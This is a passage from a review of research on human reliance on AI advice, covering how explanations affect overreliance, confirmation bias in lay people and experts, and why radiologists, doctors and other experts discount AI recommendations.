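| Rating of the justification for a right answer (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 |
| Rating of the justification for a wrong answer (1–7) | 2.81 | 5.51 |

People rated the reasons given for wrong answers as highly as those given for right ones. Explanations also made them less curious, with fewer than 30% saying they were likely to ask a follow-up question after seeing an explanation, compared with about two-thirds without one.

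Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes it roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. A reader can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject, so this fits well with the idea that explanations persuade people less when they are easier to check. But the contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would remove one of the few clues for a reader who doesn't know the answer.

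Links to sources also reduced agreement with wrong answers that had no explanation, from 78.2% to 68.2%. When a wrong answer had both links and an explanation, agreement was 76.9%, so the explanation seems to have undone most of the benefit. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link.

If explanations persuade people because they are smoothly written, more persuasive writing should persuade them more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people who predicted whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. One group saw only the AI's prediction. The other groups also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive, and the three kinds were similar in length.

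Participants' accuracy did not change reliably as the writing became more persuasive, although Marusich and colleagues had expected it to fall. The explanations did make people follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but the kind of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation in reliance. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which may have limited how much a forceful tone could mislead them. Further analyses, which the researchers had not planned in advance, suggested that the more persuasive texts made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

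*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that people trusted an answer least when its explanation began with "I am not sure", more when the explanation sounded somewhat sure, and most when it sounded certain. Longer explanations also raised people's confidence in the answer, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Perhaps any text would have a similar effect. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Shymanski and colleagues in which people found empty explanations as satisfying as useful ones. In the paper's own experiments, which used two language models as readers, explanations of energy forecasts raised confidence without improving accuracy, and the presence of text mattered more than its content. Results from language models are at most a hint about people.

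Other findings count against a simple fluency effect. In the mazes, written directions did not increase overreliance compared with a bare answer, so text alone isn't always persuasive. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people checking facts were less confident after reading a language model's explanation than after reading passages retrieved from other sources. Marusich and colleagues also describe work by Martens and colleagues, who turned SHAP values into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the values alone in 93% of cases and understood the model better, but were no more likely to agree with its decisions.

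### Do people know when they are out of their depth?

How much people rely on advice also depends on how well they think they would do without it. People who overrate their skill may reject good advice, and those who underrate it may give up correct answers. People may also overrate their ability to check an explanation, just as they overestimate how well they understand how a zip works. They may read the explanation, notice nothing wrong and feel that they have verified it.

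The available evidence suggests that less skilled people defer more to AI advice. Spitzer and colleagues grouped participants by their scores on a bird identification test, where the stronger group averaged 84% and the weaker group 39%. The weaker group was more likely to switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, but less likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong. Chen and colleagues cite a similar finding from child welfare, where less experienced caseworkers followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely and senior ones did more screening of their own.

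People who deferred more did not necessarily misjudge themselves. The bird model was right about 86% of the photographs (1,609 of 1,864) from which the researchers chose their material, and a person who scores 39% on a test would usually do well to follow such a system. To show misjudgement, researchers would have to ask people how good they think they are, compare their answers with their actual skill, and test whether the gap predicts reliance. Both comparisons above measured skill or experience, but not how good people thought they were.

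In eight cases in the think-aloud study, participants who had judged an income correctly on their own switched to the AI's wrong answer after seeing feature weights. In five of the eight, they said their own intuition was weak. The task had only two possible answers and people working alone were right just 61% of the time, so some of those correct first answers must have been lucky guesses. Participants who had guessed were right to be unsure, even though their first answers were correct.

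Explanations can also distort people's confidence. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to a wrong AI answer raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale, while the share who answered correctly fell from 21.8% to 17.2%. People may also not notice how much they rely on the AI. Of the participants who classified biographies, 91 later answered questions about the cases the AI had got wrong. They had agreed with the AI far more often on hard cases than on easy ones, but they did not report thinking about its prediction more on the hard cases.

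### Do experiments exaggerate overreliance?

Most of these participants were doing an online task for a few dollars, and many judged dozens of cases in a row, so they may have been bored. Zhang, Tong and colleagues point out in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* that well-known experiments that found overreliance gave people 20 to 50 tasks.

In one experiment, 47 people each classified 50 biographies with AI predictions, one of which was wrong in every block of five. Some people did all 50 in one sitting. Others received five at a time by WhatsApp, with at least an hour between sessions. In the single sitting, the time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10, and overreliance rose by roughly 1.5 percentage points with each block.

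People in the short sessions relied on wrong advice at least as much as those in the longer ones, which is evidence against fatigue as the cause. But participants complained about the number of sessions, so the shorter sessions may have replaced tiredness with annoyance. People might also come to trust any system they have used for a while. The experiment had 47 participants, too few to determine the cause. Explanations had no significant overall effect on overreliance with either session length. Long runs of similar cases also occur in real work, since a radiologist may read dozens of images in a day.

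Low pay is a more serious problem, because the maze experiments showed that a larger reward reduces overreliance. A doctor who could harm a patient has a stronger reason to check than someone earning a penny per answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to high-stakes work, where people may weigh losses differently. Higher stakes also can't help people who cannot check.

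The choice of questions can inflate the figures too. Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Even without an explanation, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, presumably because the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Many would have made the same mistakes without Theta, so most of the 78.2% agreement may not be reliance. Having fewer possible answers also raises agreement by chance, since someone guessing at random matches a wrong AI answer half of the time with two options but only a quarter of the time with four maze exits.

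These objections weaken claims about how common overreliance is more than claims about how explanations affect it. Kim and colleagues compared agreement with and without an explanation on the same set of questions, so the plausibility of the wrong answers can't account for the increase in agreement. In the later biography experiment, researchers avoided the problem by choosing cases in which most volunteers had disagreed with the AI's wrong answer, and by measuring what participants said without advice. The AI's advice still shifted participants' answers towards its mistakes, even in the easiest cases.

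These experiments may understate overreliance, because researchers often include far more AI errors than a real system would make so that they have enough to study. Ford and Keane's network was about 96% accurate, but 43% of the readings they showed people were wrong. Someone who sees that many mistakes has good reason to be suspicious. When a system is wrong only once in 25 cases, the expected gain from each check is about a tenth as large, and people may stop checking long before a serious mistake appears.

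## Does confirmation bias affect lay users more than experts?

People who check an AI system's answer may look only for evidence that it is right. They may also readily accept an explanation that fits what they already believe and dismiss one that doesn't. Researchers call both habits confirmation bias. There are reasons to expect the first mainly in lay users and the second mainly in experts, but the available experiments don't settle the question.

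### Two habits with one name

Once people have a hypothesis, it guides what evidence they look for and how they interpret that evidence, according to *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*. When people get advice from an AI, the hypothesis can be the system's or their own.

Suppose a system classifies a mole as melanoma. A lay user with no opinion may seek support for the AI's suggestion by looking for a ragged border and stopping once they find something that could pass for one. A dermatologist who already thinks the mole is harmless may protect that belief by dismissing the same border as unimportant, although she would have accepted an explanation that listed signs of a harmless mole. Health Education England's guidance on clinical AI splits this habit of protecting an earlier belief in two: accepting AI information uncritically when it agrees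 with intuition, and "rejection bias", dismissing it without proper thought when it doesn't.

People with no view of their own should be more likely to search for evidence that supports the AI's suggestion, because it is the only hypothesis they have. The tendency to protect a belief should be stronger in people who hold it confidently. Experts should therefore show this tendency more, since they more often have settled views about their subject. This hypothesis may fail for either group, because lay people often have firm opinions about their own health and an expert may have none about an unfamiliar case.

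The two habits also cause different mistakes. Searching for support leads to overreliance when the AI is wrong. Protecting a belief leads to underreliance when the AI is right and the person is wrong, but when the person is right, it can keep them from following bad advice.

### Do people search for evidence that a suggestion is right?

Researchers have to record what people look at to observe a biased search. *Experts’ Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* describes an experiment that did this with psychiatrists, without AI. The case led them to initially diagnose depression, although the patient had Alzheimer's disease. They then saw a list of 12 further items, six pointing to each disease, and chose which ones they wanted to know more about.

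| How they searched | Share of psychiatrists | Reached the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly for evidence of depression | 13% | 30% |
| Evenly | 44% | 53% |
| Mostly for evidence against depression | 43% | 73% |

Most of these experts did not search in a biased way, even after the case had misled them. But Neal, MacLean and colleagues (2024), in *Confirmatory Information Seeking Is Robust in Psychologists’ Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that psychologists tended to look for information that supported what they already believed. Professional training evidently doesn't remove this bias, though neither study shows whether lay people are more prone to it.

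Other studies infer the habit from people's answers. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, trainee doctors tended to accept suggested diagnoses, half of which were wrong. It made no difference whether the right or the wrong suggestions came first. The paper calls this a confirmatory tendency, but a trainee can also accept a suggestion without searching for any evidence.

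Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured how much evidence people needed before they agreed that something was there. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The researchers used two measures from signal detection theory, a method for separating a person's ability from their willingness to say yes:

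ability = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that a person reports, F is the share of absent themes that they report, and Z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who reports 50% of real themes and 2.3% of absent ones has an ability of 2 and a threshold of 1. If they start reporting 69% of real themes and 6.7% of absent ones, their ability is still 2, but their threshold has fallen to 0.5, which means they need less evidence to report a theme.

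AI recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with no AI, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups.

People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from absent ones, but their thresholds were no different. Benk and Miller go too far in concluding that experts are just as susceptible as novices, because their "experts" were members of the public who knew this kind of puzzle better. Similar thresholds overall also don't show that the recommendations lowered the threshold equally for people with more and less knowledge.

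The doctors described earlier, who kept following an AI's wrong classifications even as patients' outcomes contradicted them, may have been looking for supporting evidence. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* suggests that expertise might not help because experts may learn about causes with much the same mental shortcuts as novices, and so see a causal link whenever a treatment and recovery are both common.

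### How an explanation changes a belief

There is better evidence about how people protect beliefs, because researchers can measure a belief before and after an explanation. A simple formula describes the change:

new belief = a × old belief + (1 − a) × explanation

The number a measures how firmly a person holds on to the old belief. If a is 1, they ignore the explanation, and if a is 0, they adopt it completely. Suppose an estate agent thinks a balcony adds 200 euros per square metre to an apartment's price, and an AI system's explanation gives a figure of 600. If a is 0.6, the agent's new belief is 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 600 = 360 euros.

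Now suppose that, according to the explanation, a balcony instead lowers the price by 200 euros. This is also 400 euros from the agent's belief, but in the direction that contradicts it. If a is still 0.6, the new belief is 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 200 = 40 euros, so the agent moves by 160 euros in both cases. For an agent with confirmation bias, a is larger when the explanation contradicts its belief. If a rises to 0.8, the new belief is 120 euros, and the agent moves only half as far.

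### Lay people lending money

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, ran one study with lay people and another with professionals. In the first, 607 people recruited online played an investment game. In each round they had 10 units of money, which they could keep or lend to a stranger. If the stranger repaid, the lender ended up with 20 units, and otherwise with nothing. The strangers were real people who had decided in an earlier study whether to repay.

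Participants saw ten facts about each borrower, including how competitive, patient and agreeable the person was. They made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI system's prediction, then ten more alone about the same borrowers as in the first stage. They never learned how any decision turned out. About half of the participants also saw LIME explanations during the middle stage. The study's supplement, *Explainable AI and Information Processing*, describes these as coloured bars. A long red bar meant that a trait was strong evidence against repayment, and a short green bar meant that it was weak evidence in favour.

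Participants initially gave the most weight to agreeableness, but the explanations showed that it hardly affected the AI's predictions. They gave it about 45% less weight while they could see the explanations, then went back to their earlier weighting once the explanations were removed. Participants also treated competitiveness as a bad sign and patience as a good one at first, and the explanations matched both beliefs. Seeing the explanations increased the weight they gave to competitiveness by 149% and to patience by 59%, and these changes lasted into the final stage. Predictions without explanations had no reliable lasting effect on how participants weighed any trait.

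The explanations also made people's decisions worse.

| Share of decisions that earned the most | Alone, before | With AI | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare predictions | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions with explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

Much of the damage came from the strengthened belief about competitive people. The most competitive borrowers repaid 77.4% of the time and the others 79.8%, so there was little reason to avoid competitive borrowers. But when the AI predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, people who saw explanations refused to lend in 46.5% of cases, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only the prediction.

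The fall in accuracy is not a measure of confirmation bias, however, because anything that made people more cautious about lending would have lowered their accuracy. Nearly four in five borrowers repaid, so a person who lent to everyone would have been more accurate than the AI, which was right about 69% of the time.

Memory may also explain the lasting changes. The traits that confirmed people's beliefs had long bars, while agreeableness had a short one, and people may find it easier to remember that a trait matters than that it doesn't. Bauer and colleagues inferred beliefs from lending decisions instead of asking about them, and they acknowledge that this study could not test confirmation bias directly.

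### Estate agents pricing apartments

Their second study examined this question with 153 people from the German real-estate industry, who had an average of 13.8 years of experience. Participants estimated the price per square metre of apartments that differed in only three ways: whether they were in Frankfurt or Cologne, whether they had a balcony, and how many people in the district voted for the Green party. Before and after the main task, participants used sliders to show how many euros they thought each feature added or subtracted. In between, they priced eight apartments with no help, with an AI prediction, or with a prediction and SHAP values in euros.

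Beliefs about a feature changed by an average of 166 euros among people with no help, 165 among those who saw predictions and 299 among those who saw explanations. Experts are therefore quite willing to learn from an explanation. They also applied what they learned to Chemnitz, a much cheaper city that the AI had no data on. When they later priced an apartment there in a district with few Green voters, those who had seen explanations gave an average of 3,140 euros, compared with 5,141 among those who had seen only predictions.

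To test for confirmation bias, Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming if it matched the person's earlier belief about whether the feature raised or lowered the price. They then estimated how strongly the explanation influenced the new belief. This influence corresponds to 1 − a in the formula, although their statistical model did not require the two weights to add up to 1.

| Earlier beliefs | Influence of conflicting explanations | Extra influence if confirming | Influence of confirming explanations |
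|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.303 | 0.166 (significant) | 0.469 |
| Held with low confidence | 0.344 | 0.107 (not significant) | 0.451 |
| Held with high confidence | 0.145 | 0.301 (significant) | 0.446 |

Explanations that confirmed people's beliefs influenced confident and unconfident people about equally. Confidence made a difference only when the explanation conflicted with the belief, in which case confident people hardly changed their minds. The hypothesis predicts this pattern for people with settled views.

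Counting an explanation as confirming whenever its sign matches that of the agent's belief is crude. If an agent believes a balcony is worth 200 euros and the explanation values it at 600, the explanation counts as confirming, although it shows that the agent was badly wrong. But the main results held under a stricter definition that would exclude this case.

The evidence for a difference between confident and unconfident beliefs is weaker. One effect was significant and the other was not, but the difference between them could be due to chance. It is 0.194, with an uncertainty of about 0.12 based on the published standard errors.

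The confident agents may also have been reasonable. Bauer and colleagues argue that someone following Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, would give confirming and conflicting explanations equal weight, but this is true only if the agents had already decided how much to trust the system. If a system's explanation indicates that balconies lower apartment prices, an agent who has sold hundreds of apartments could sensibly conclude that the system is unreliable.

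The two studies can't show whether lay people or experts are more biased. The lay people judged borrowers from coloured bars, the experts judged apartments from amounts in euros, and the researchers measured the two groups' beliefs in different ways.

### Lay people diagnosing themselves

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, tested how lay people react when an AI agrees or disagrees with a diagnosis they have already made. The study had 81 participants, who each read eight descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each description, they chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A recorded voice, presented as an AI system's, then recommended a diagnosis and gave two or three sentences of reasons. The researchers arranged for it to agree with each person in half the cases.

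People changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. The paper counts this difference as part of the evidence for confirmation bias, but acknowledges that deference alone could produce it. If people had strongly protected their beliefs, they would have kept their diagnosis more often when the AI disagreed.

The main argument for confirmation bias is therefore based on confidence, which rose by 0.96 points after agreement but fell by only 0.09 after disagreement. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues argue that an unbiased person would have lost about as much confidence as they gained, but this isn't true when people can change their answer.

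Suppose Omar reads about a headache. He gives migraine a 50% chance, tension headache 30% and sinusitis 20%. He believes that the AI is right half of the time and otherwise names either wrong diagnosis equally often. If he follows Bayes' rule exactly, he will react like this:

| The AI recommends | Omar's final diagnosis | His confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| Migraine | Migraine | 67% |
| Tension headache | Tension headache | 46% |
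| Sinusitis | Migraine | 42% |

Omar has no bias, yet his confidence rises by 17 points when the AI agrees with him and falls by only 4 or 8 when it disagrees. The drop is smaller because disagreement often leads him to a different diagnosis that he finds almost as convincing. In the experiment, people who kept their diagnosis after disagreement lost 0.36 points of confidence, while those who switched gained 0.24. To detect confirmation bias, the researchers would have needed to ask how confident people still were in their first diagnosis.

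The experiment shows that lay people give up a tentative view easily. Their confidence before the AI gave its answer averaged about 4.4 out of 7, and nobody's own health was at stake. Someone who has worried about a symptom for weeks may hold on to a diagnosis much more firmly.

A chatbot that tends to agree with its users would also give them far more confirmation than this experiment did. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) cites evidence from Batista and Griffiths that using AI may increase confirmation bias in a classic reasoning test, but presents its own findings about such chatbots as reassuring.

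### Psychologists and pathologists

Anna Bashkirova and Dario Krpan (2024) asked mental-health professionals and students to make a preliminary diagnosis from a written case before seeing an AI system's triage recommendation. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues report that participants trusted the recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) report in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* that those participants who rated their expertise higher were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their opinion.

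The second finding comes closest to showing that expertise strengthens confirmation bias. But participants rated their own expertise, and someone who is usually right should be more doubtful of advice that contradicts them. Whether the sceptics were biased depends on how often they were right compared with the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues ran an experiment with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from a real AI model. For half of the images, they worked against a ten-second countdown.

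The researchers focused on "false confirmation", in which an expert's mistake and the AI's mistake support each other. They estimated how much weight the final answer gave to the expert's first estimate and how much it gave to the AI's.

| Distance between the two estimates | Weight of own estimate | Weight of AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 percentage points | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| More than 15 percentage points | 0.47 | 0.43 |

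The experts apparently gave the AI more weight when it roughly agreed with them, much as the doctors discussed earlier preferred heat maps that fitted their knowledge. But the two rows are not strictly comparable. The researchers filtered the cases in the first row but not the second, keeping only those in which the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final answer were all too high or all too low. Choosing cases partly by their final answer can change the weights even if the experts have no confirmation bias. It is also hard to tell which of two estimates a person followed when the estimates are close together.

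Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to worsen confirmation bias, but concluded that it reduced it. They compared the distance between the AI's estimate and the expert's first answer with the distance between the AI's estimate and the expert's final answer. Each extra percentage point of initial distance corresponded to an extra 0.65 points of final distance without the countdown and 0.56 points with it.

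The countdown may have made people follow the AI more, which could explain this result without confirmation bias. A pathologist who always moved 35% of the way towards the AI, whether it agreed or not, would produce 0.65, and one who always moved 44% of the way would produce 0.56. A separate measure of reliance, on which 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer, also rose from 0.49 to 0.55. The researchers themselves suggest that automation bias took over when time was short.

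*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the pathologists' estimates, found that those with more professional experience depended less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. They may have been protecting their existing beliefs, but the same pattern would appear if experienced people gave all advice less weight, including advice that agreed with them.

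### Has anyone tested both groups on one task?

Two studies compared clinicians with different levels of experience. In one, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images before and after seeing an AI system's recommendation. When the recommendation differed from their first diagnosis, professors accepted it in 65.8% of cases, senior trainees in 84.0% and junior trainees in 79.7%. Professors kept their own diagnoses most often, which fits the hypothesis, but acceptance did not fall steadily with experience, since senior trainees accepted the recommendation more often than junior trainees. Each group also disagreed with the AI about different images, so the professors may have had better reasons to reject its recommendations.

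By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* suggests that experts are less prone to confirmation bias than non-experts. Examiners in the study looked for disease in the oesophagus, the tube between the throat and the stomach. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis after the AI had recommended the same one (p = 0.042), whereas confirmation bias would have made them more likely to keep it.

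Neither study compared clinicians with lay people, and the evidence doesn't show which group confirmation bias affects more. The estate agents' results support the idea that people hold on to beliefs they are confident in, and the self-diagnosis results suggest that lay people readily give up tentative ones. But lay people who are confident in a belief might hold on to it just as confident experts do.

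To find out, researchers could use sliders to record what estate agents and tenants already believe, then have both groups price the same apartments. They would also need to randomly assign each person a confirming or a conflicting explanation. In the original study, which explanation the agents saw depended on their existing beliefs, so those who saw conflicting explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

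## Do experts reject AI advice and explanations too readily?

The estate agents who were surest of their beliefs hardly changed their minds when an AI system's explanation contradicted them. Many researchers think most professionals behave like this. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that experts discount even superior recommendations and that novices follow poor ones. It cites work by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists who dismissed AI advice were more likely to make a wrong diagnosis.

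To show that experts reject AI advice too often, though, a study has to measure what they do with the advice and how much rejecting it makes their decisions worse, not only what they say about it.

### Lower ratings, same diagnoses

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, measured attitudes and decisions. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The physicians often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists do. Everyone saw eight X-rays, each with a short patient history, a suggested diagnosis and the findings it was based on. Two of the eight diagnoses were wrong.

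Human experts had prepared all the advice. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that it came from an AI system called CHEST-AI, and told others that it came from a radiologist called Dr. S. Johnson. They described both as performing on par with experts. Any difference between these groups would therefore come from the label.

Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as coming from AI, while the other physicians' ratings didn't reliably change. But the label had no reliable effect on either group's diagnoses.

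| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | about 10% | about 25% |
| Accepted wrong advice | about 50% | about 62% |
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28.3% | 17.3% |

The first two rows follow from the paper's other figures and combine advice with either label. They count against the idea that experts reject too much, because the radiologists rejected right advice less often than the other physicians did and accepted half of the wrong advice.

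The 27.5% who accepted both wrong diagnoses may be no more gullible than the other radiologists. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, about 25% would accept both by chance. Some might also have made the same mistakes without the advice, which can't be checked because everyone saw it before answering. The researchers counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, even if the physician replaced it with another wrong one.

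Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings didn't reflect what the radiologists really thought. About two-thirds of the radiologists were under 35, so the study provides less evidence about radiologists with decades of practice.

### How much weight do radiologists give AI?

Experts' reactions to an AI label don't show whether they use a real AI system as much as they should. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* by having 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability of disease from past patients' chest X-rays. They did this with and without predictions from a 2019 AI model, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the combined judgement of five experienced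 chest radiologists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference.

To find out why, the researchers estimated how much weight radiologists gave to the AI and to their own reading. In terms of odds, their best-fitting model is

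final odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI evidence)^0.26

AI evidence means how many times more likely the AI's output is for a patient with the disease than for one without it. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's output is eight times more likely if the patient has it. If her assessment and the AI's output were independent, she should multiply her odds by eight, which gives 2 to 1, or 67%. With the weights in the model, she arrives at only 34%.

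This exaggerates her mistake, because her reading and the AI's output are based on the same X-ray and so aren't independent evidence. If both reflect the same faint shadow, the AI's output adds little to what she already knows, and she would be right to discount it. In a version of the model that allows for this overlap, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.53 and their own 1.02. They still gave the AI too little weight, but by less than the first pair of numbers suggests.

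Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI as an independent second opinion. When the AI gave a disease a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their own estimates, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. AI help therefore improved their accuracy when the AI gave a very low probability, and reduced it when the probability was intermediate. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would not correct this mistake.

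The researchers recommend assigning most cases to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to both, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the paper's authors, also argued for separate roles in an editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol. In a Radiological Society of North America press release about the editorial (RSNA, 2025), he describes radiology as "stuck between distrust and dependence".

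### A dipstick and an equally accurate AI

*AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) compared AI with a test that doctors already know. In the study, 372 Danish primary care doctors were given descriptions of patients with a possible urinary tract infection. They estimated the probability of a bacterial infection before and after seeing a positive or negative result, which came from a urine dipstick for some doctors and from a hypothetical AI tool for others.

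Both were positive for 80% of infected patients and 40% of uninfected ones, so a positive result is twice as likely if the patient is infected, and a negative result is three times as likely if the patient isn't. A doctor who initially estimates a 50% chance of infection should therefore raise that to 67% after a positive result and lower it to 25% after a negative one.

Doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third effectively ignored the AI. Those who used it adjusted their estimates by about the right amount after positive results but too little after negative ones, as if both were equally informative. They were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick, so their caution about AI could lead to unnecessary treatment.

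The doctors probably weren't making a careful allowance for overlap between the AI tool's result and what they already knew about the patient. The tool drew on the patient's medical history, and they had already read about the patient's other conditions and prescriptions, so its result may have seemed less new than a chemical test of the urine, which could justify giving it less weight. But Huang and colleagues also tested a more obvious overlap, in which doctors knew that the AI's result already took the dipstick into account. The doctors still responded to the two results almost exactly as if they were independent.

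### Experts also ignore other people

Some of this reluctance applies to advice from any source. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that national security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. But the professionals also heavily discounted advice from other people, so they weren't averse to algorithms in particular.

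Chess players do something similar. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, asked 102 tournament players in Lebanon to judge which side was ahead in various positions, and by how much. Players could revise their answers after seeing those of a human adviser. One adviser, an International Master, was right 75% of the time and had a higher rating than any participant.

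The master's advice raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points among both the stronger and the weaker half of the players. If they had followed advice whenever it was likely to be better than their own judgement, the stronger players could have gained another 22.0 points and the weaker ones another 30.0. The weaker players missed out on more because they had more room to improve, not because they were more stubborn. When they knew the adviser was the master and disagreed with him, they kept their own answer 47% of the time, compared with 53% for the stronger players.

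The researchers didn't test computer advice, partly because chess players have treated computer analysis as the gold standard since the program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Experts' aversion to machines can evidently fade.

### Why do experts hold back?

The most obvious reason people reject AI advice is confidence in their own judgement. Estimates in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs, suggest that people give AI advice less weight when they are more confident in their own view, and more weight when they believe the AI is more accurate. Giving the advice less weight can be sensible if their confidence is justified.

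In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019), 529 people recruited online played a game in which three diners split a restaurant bill and repeatedly choose between a cheap dish (hot dogs) and an expensive one (lobster). Lobster is the better choice in any single round, but ordering hot dogs can bring a player more benefit later if the others do the same. Players could consult an AI adviser called the Dining Guru. They made the best choice 59% of the time, while the adviser's recommendations were right 78% of the time in its best version and 60% in its worst.

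People who claimed more familiarity with such games followed the adviser less often. Their actual knowledge, measured by a test of the rules and strategy, had no direct effect on how often they followed the advice. Those who claimed more familiarity also scored lower on the test and said they trusted the adviser more. The link with trust is less certain, because it would also appear if some people gave high ratings on every questionnaire. None of the players were professionals. The researchers also measured confidence instead of changing it, so they can't show that it caused people to reject the advice.

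Experts may also worry about how their reliance on AI looks to others. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 freelancers to sort images with AI recommendations. An HR specialist would review their work and help decide who was invited back at double the pay. Some freelancers learned that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others learned that the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI.

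The second group switched to the AI's answer less often than the first (26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5%) and was less accurate (76.4%, compared with 79.1%). Their fears were reasonable, because when Almog rehired some of the freelancers to evaluate others, these evaluators penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one mistake, even though their pay depended only on the accuracy of the person they were paired with.

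Almog assigned people to the groups at random, so this is good evidence that being watched reduces reliance on AI. But the freelancers were not domain experts, and they risked losing a small job. A doctor who is accountable for harm to a patient faces a different pressure, which could lead the doctor to rely on AI more or less. Overruling an AI that turns out to be right may be as hard to defend in court as following one that turns out to be wrong.

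Experts may also reject AI advice because they have seen the AI make mistakes. *Training and AI Aversion* describes an experiment that compared people trained in a prediction task with people who had equivalent experience but no training. The trained group was slightly more willing to accept AI advice. But after seeing the AI do worse than they had, they reduced the weight they gave its advice more than the untrained group did, and they relied on it more after it had outperformed them. In follow-up studies, the effect extended to unrelated tasks.

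It is reasonable to trust an AI system somewhat less after it makes a mistake. Suppose a doctor thinks a system is equally likely to be 90% or 70% accurate. After one error, the chance that it is 90% accurate falls from 50% to 25%, and its expected accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. That would justify a little more caution, but not abandoning the system, let alone distrusting it on a different task.

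Experts also suspect that AI misses what they know from experience. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports four studies of investment decisions. Experts in these studies believed that AI could use explicit knowledge well but doubted that it could use tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. Whether they accepted the AI's advice depended on what it recommended.

Agarwal and colleagues' experiment allows a more direct test of whether experts discount AI advice when the AI lacks context. The radiologists knew that the AI had seen only the X-ray. If this made them discount its predictions, they should have moved less towards them when they had the clinical history than when they didn't. The researchers found no significant difference. However, the AI gave only probabilities, and an explanation that visibly leaves out the patient's history might remind doctors that the AI hasn't seen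 it.

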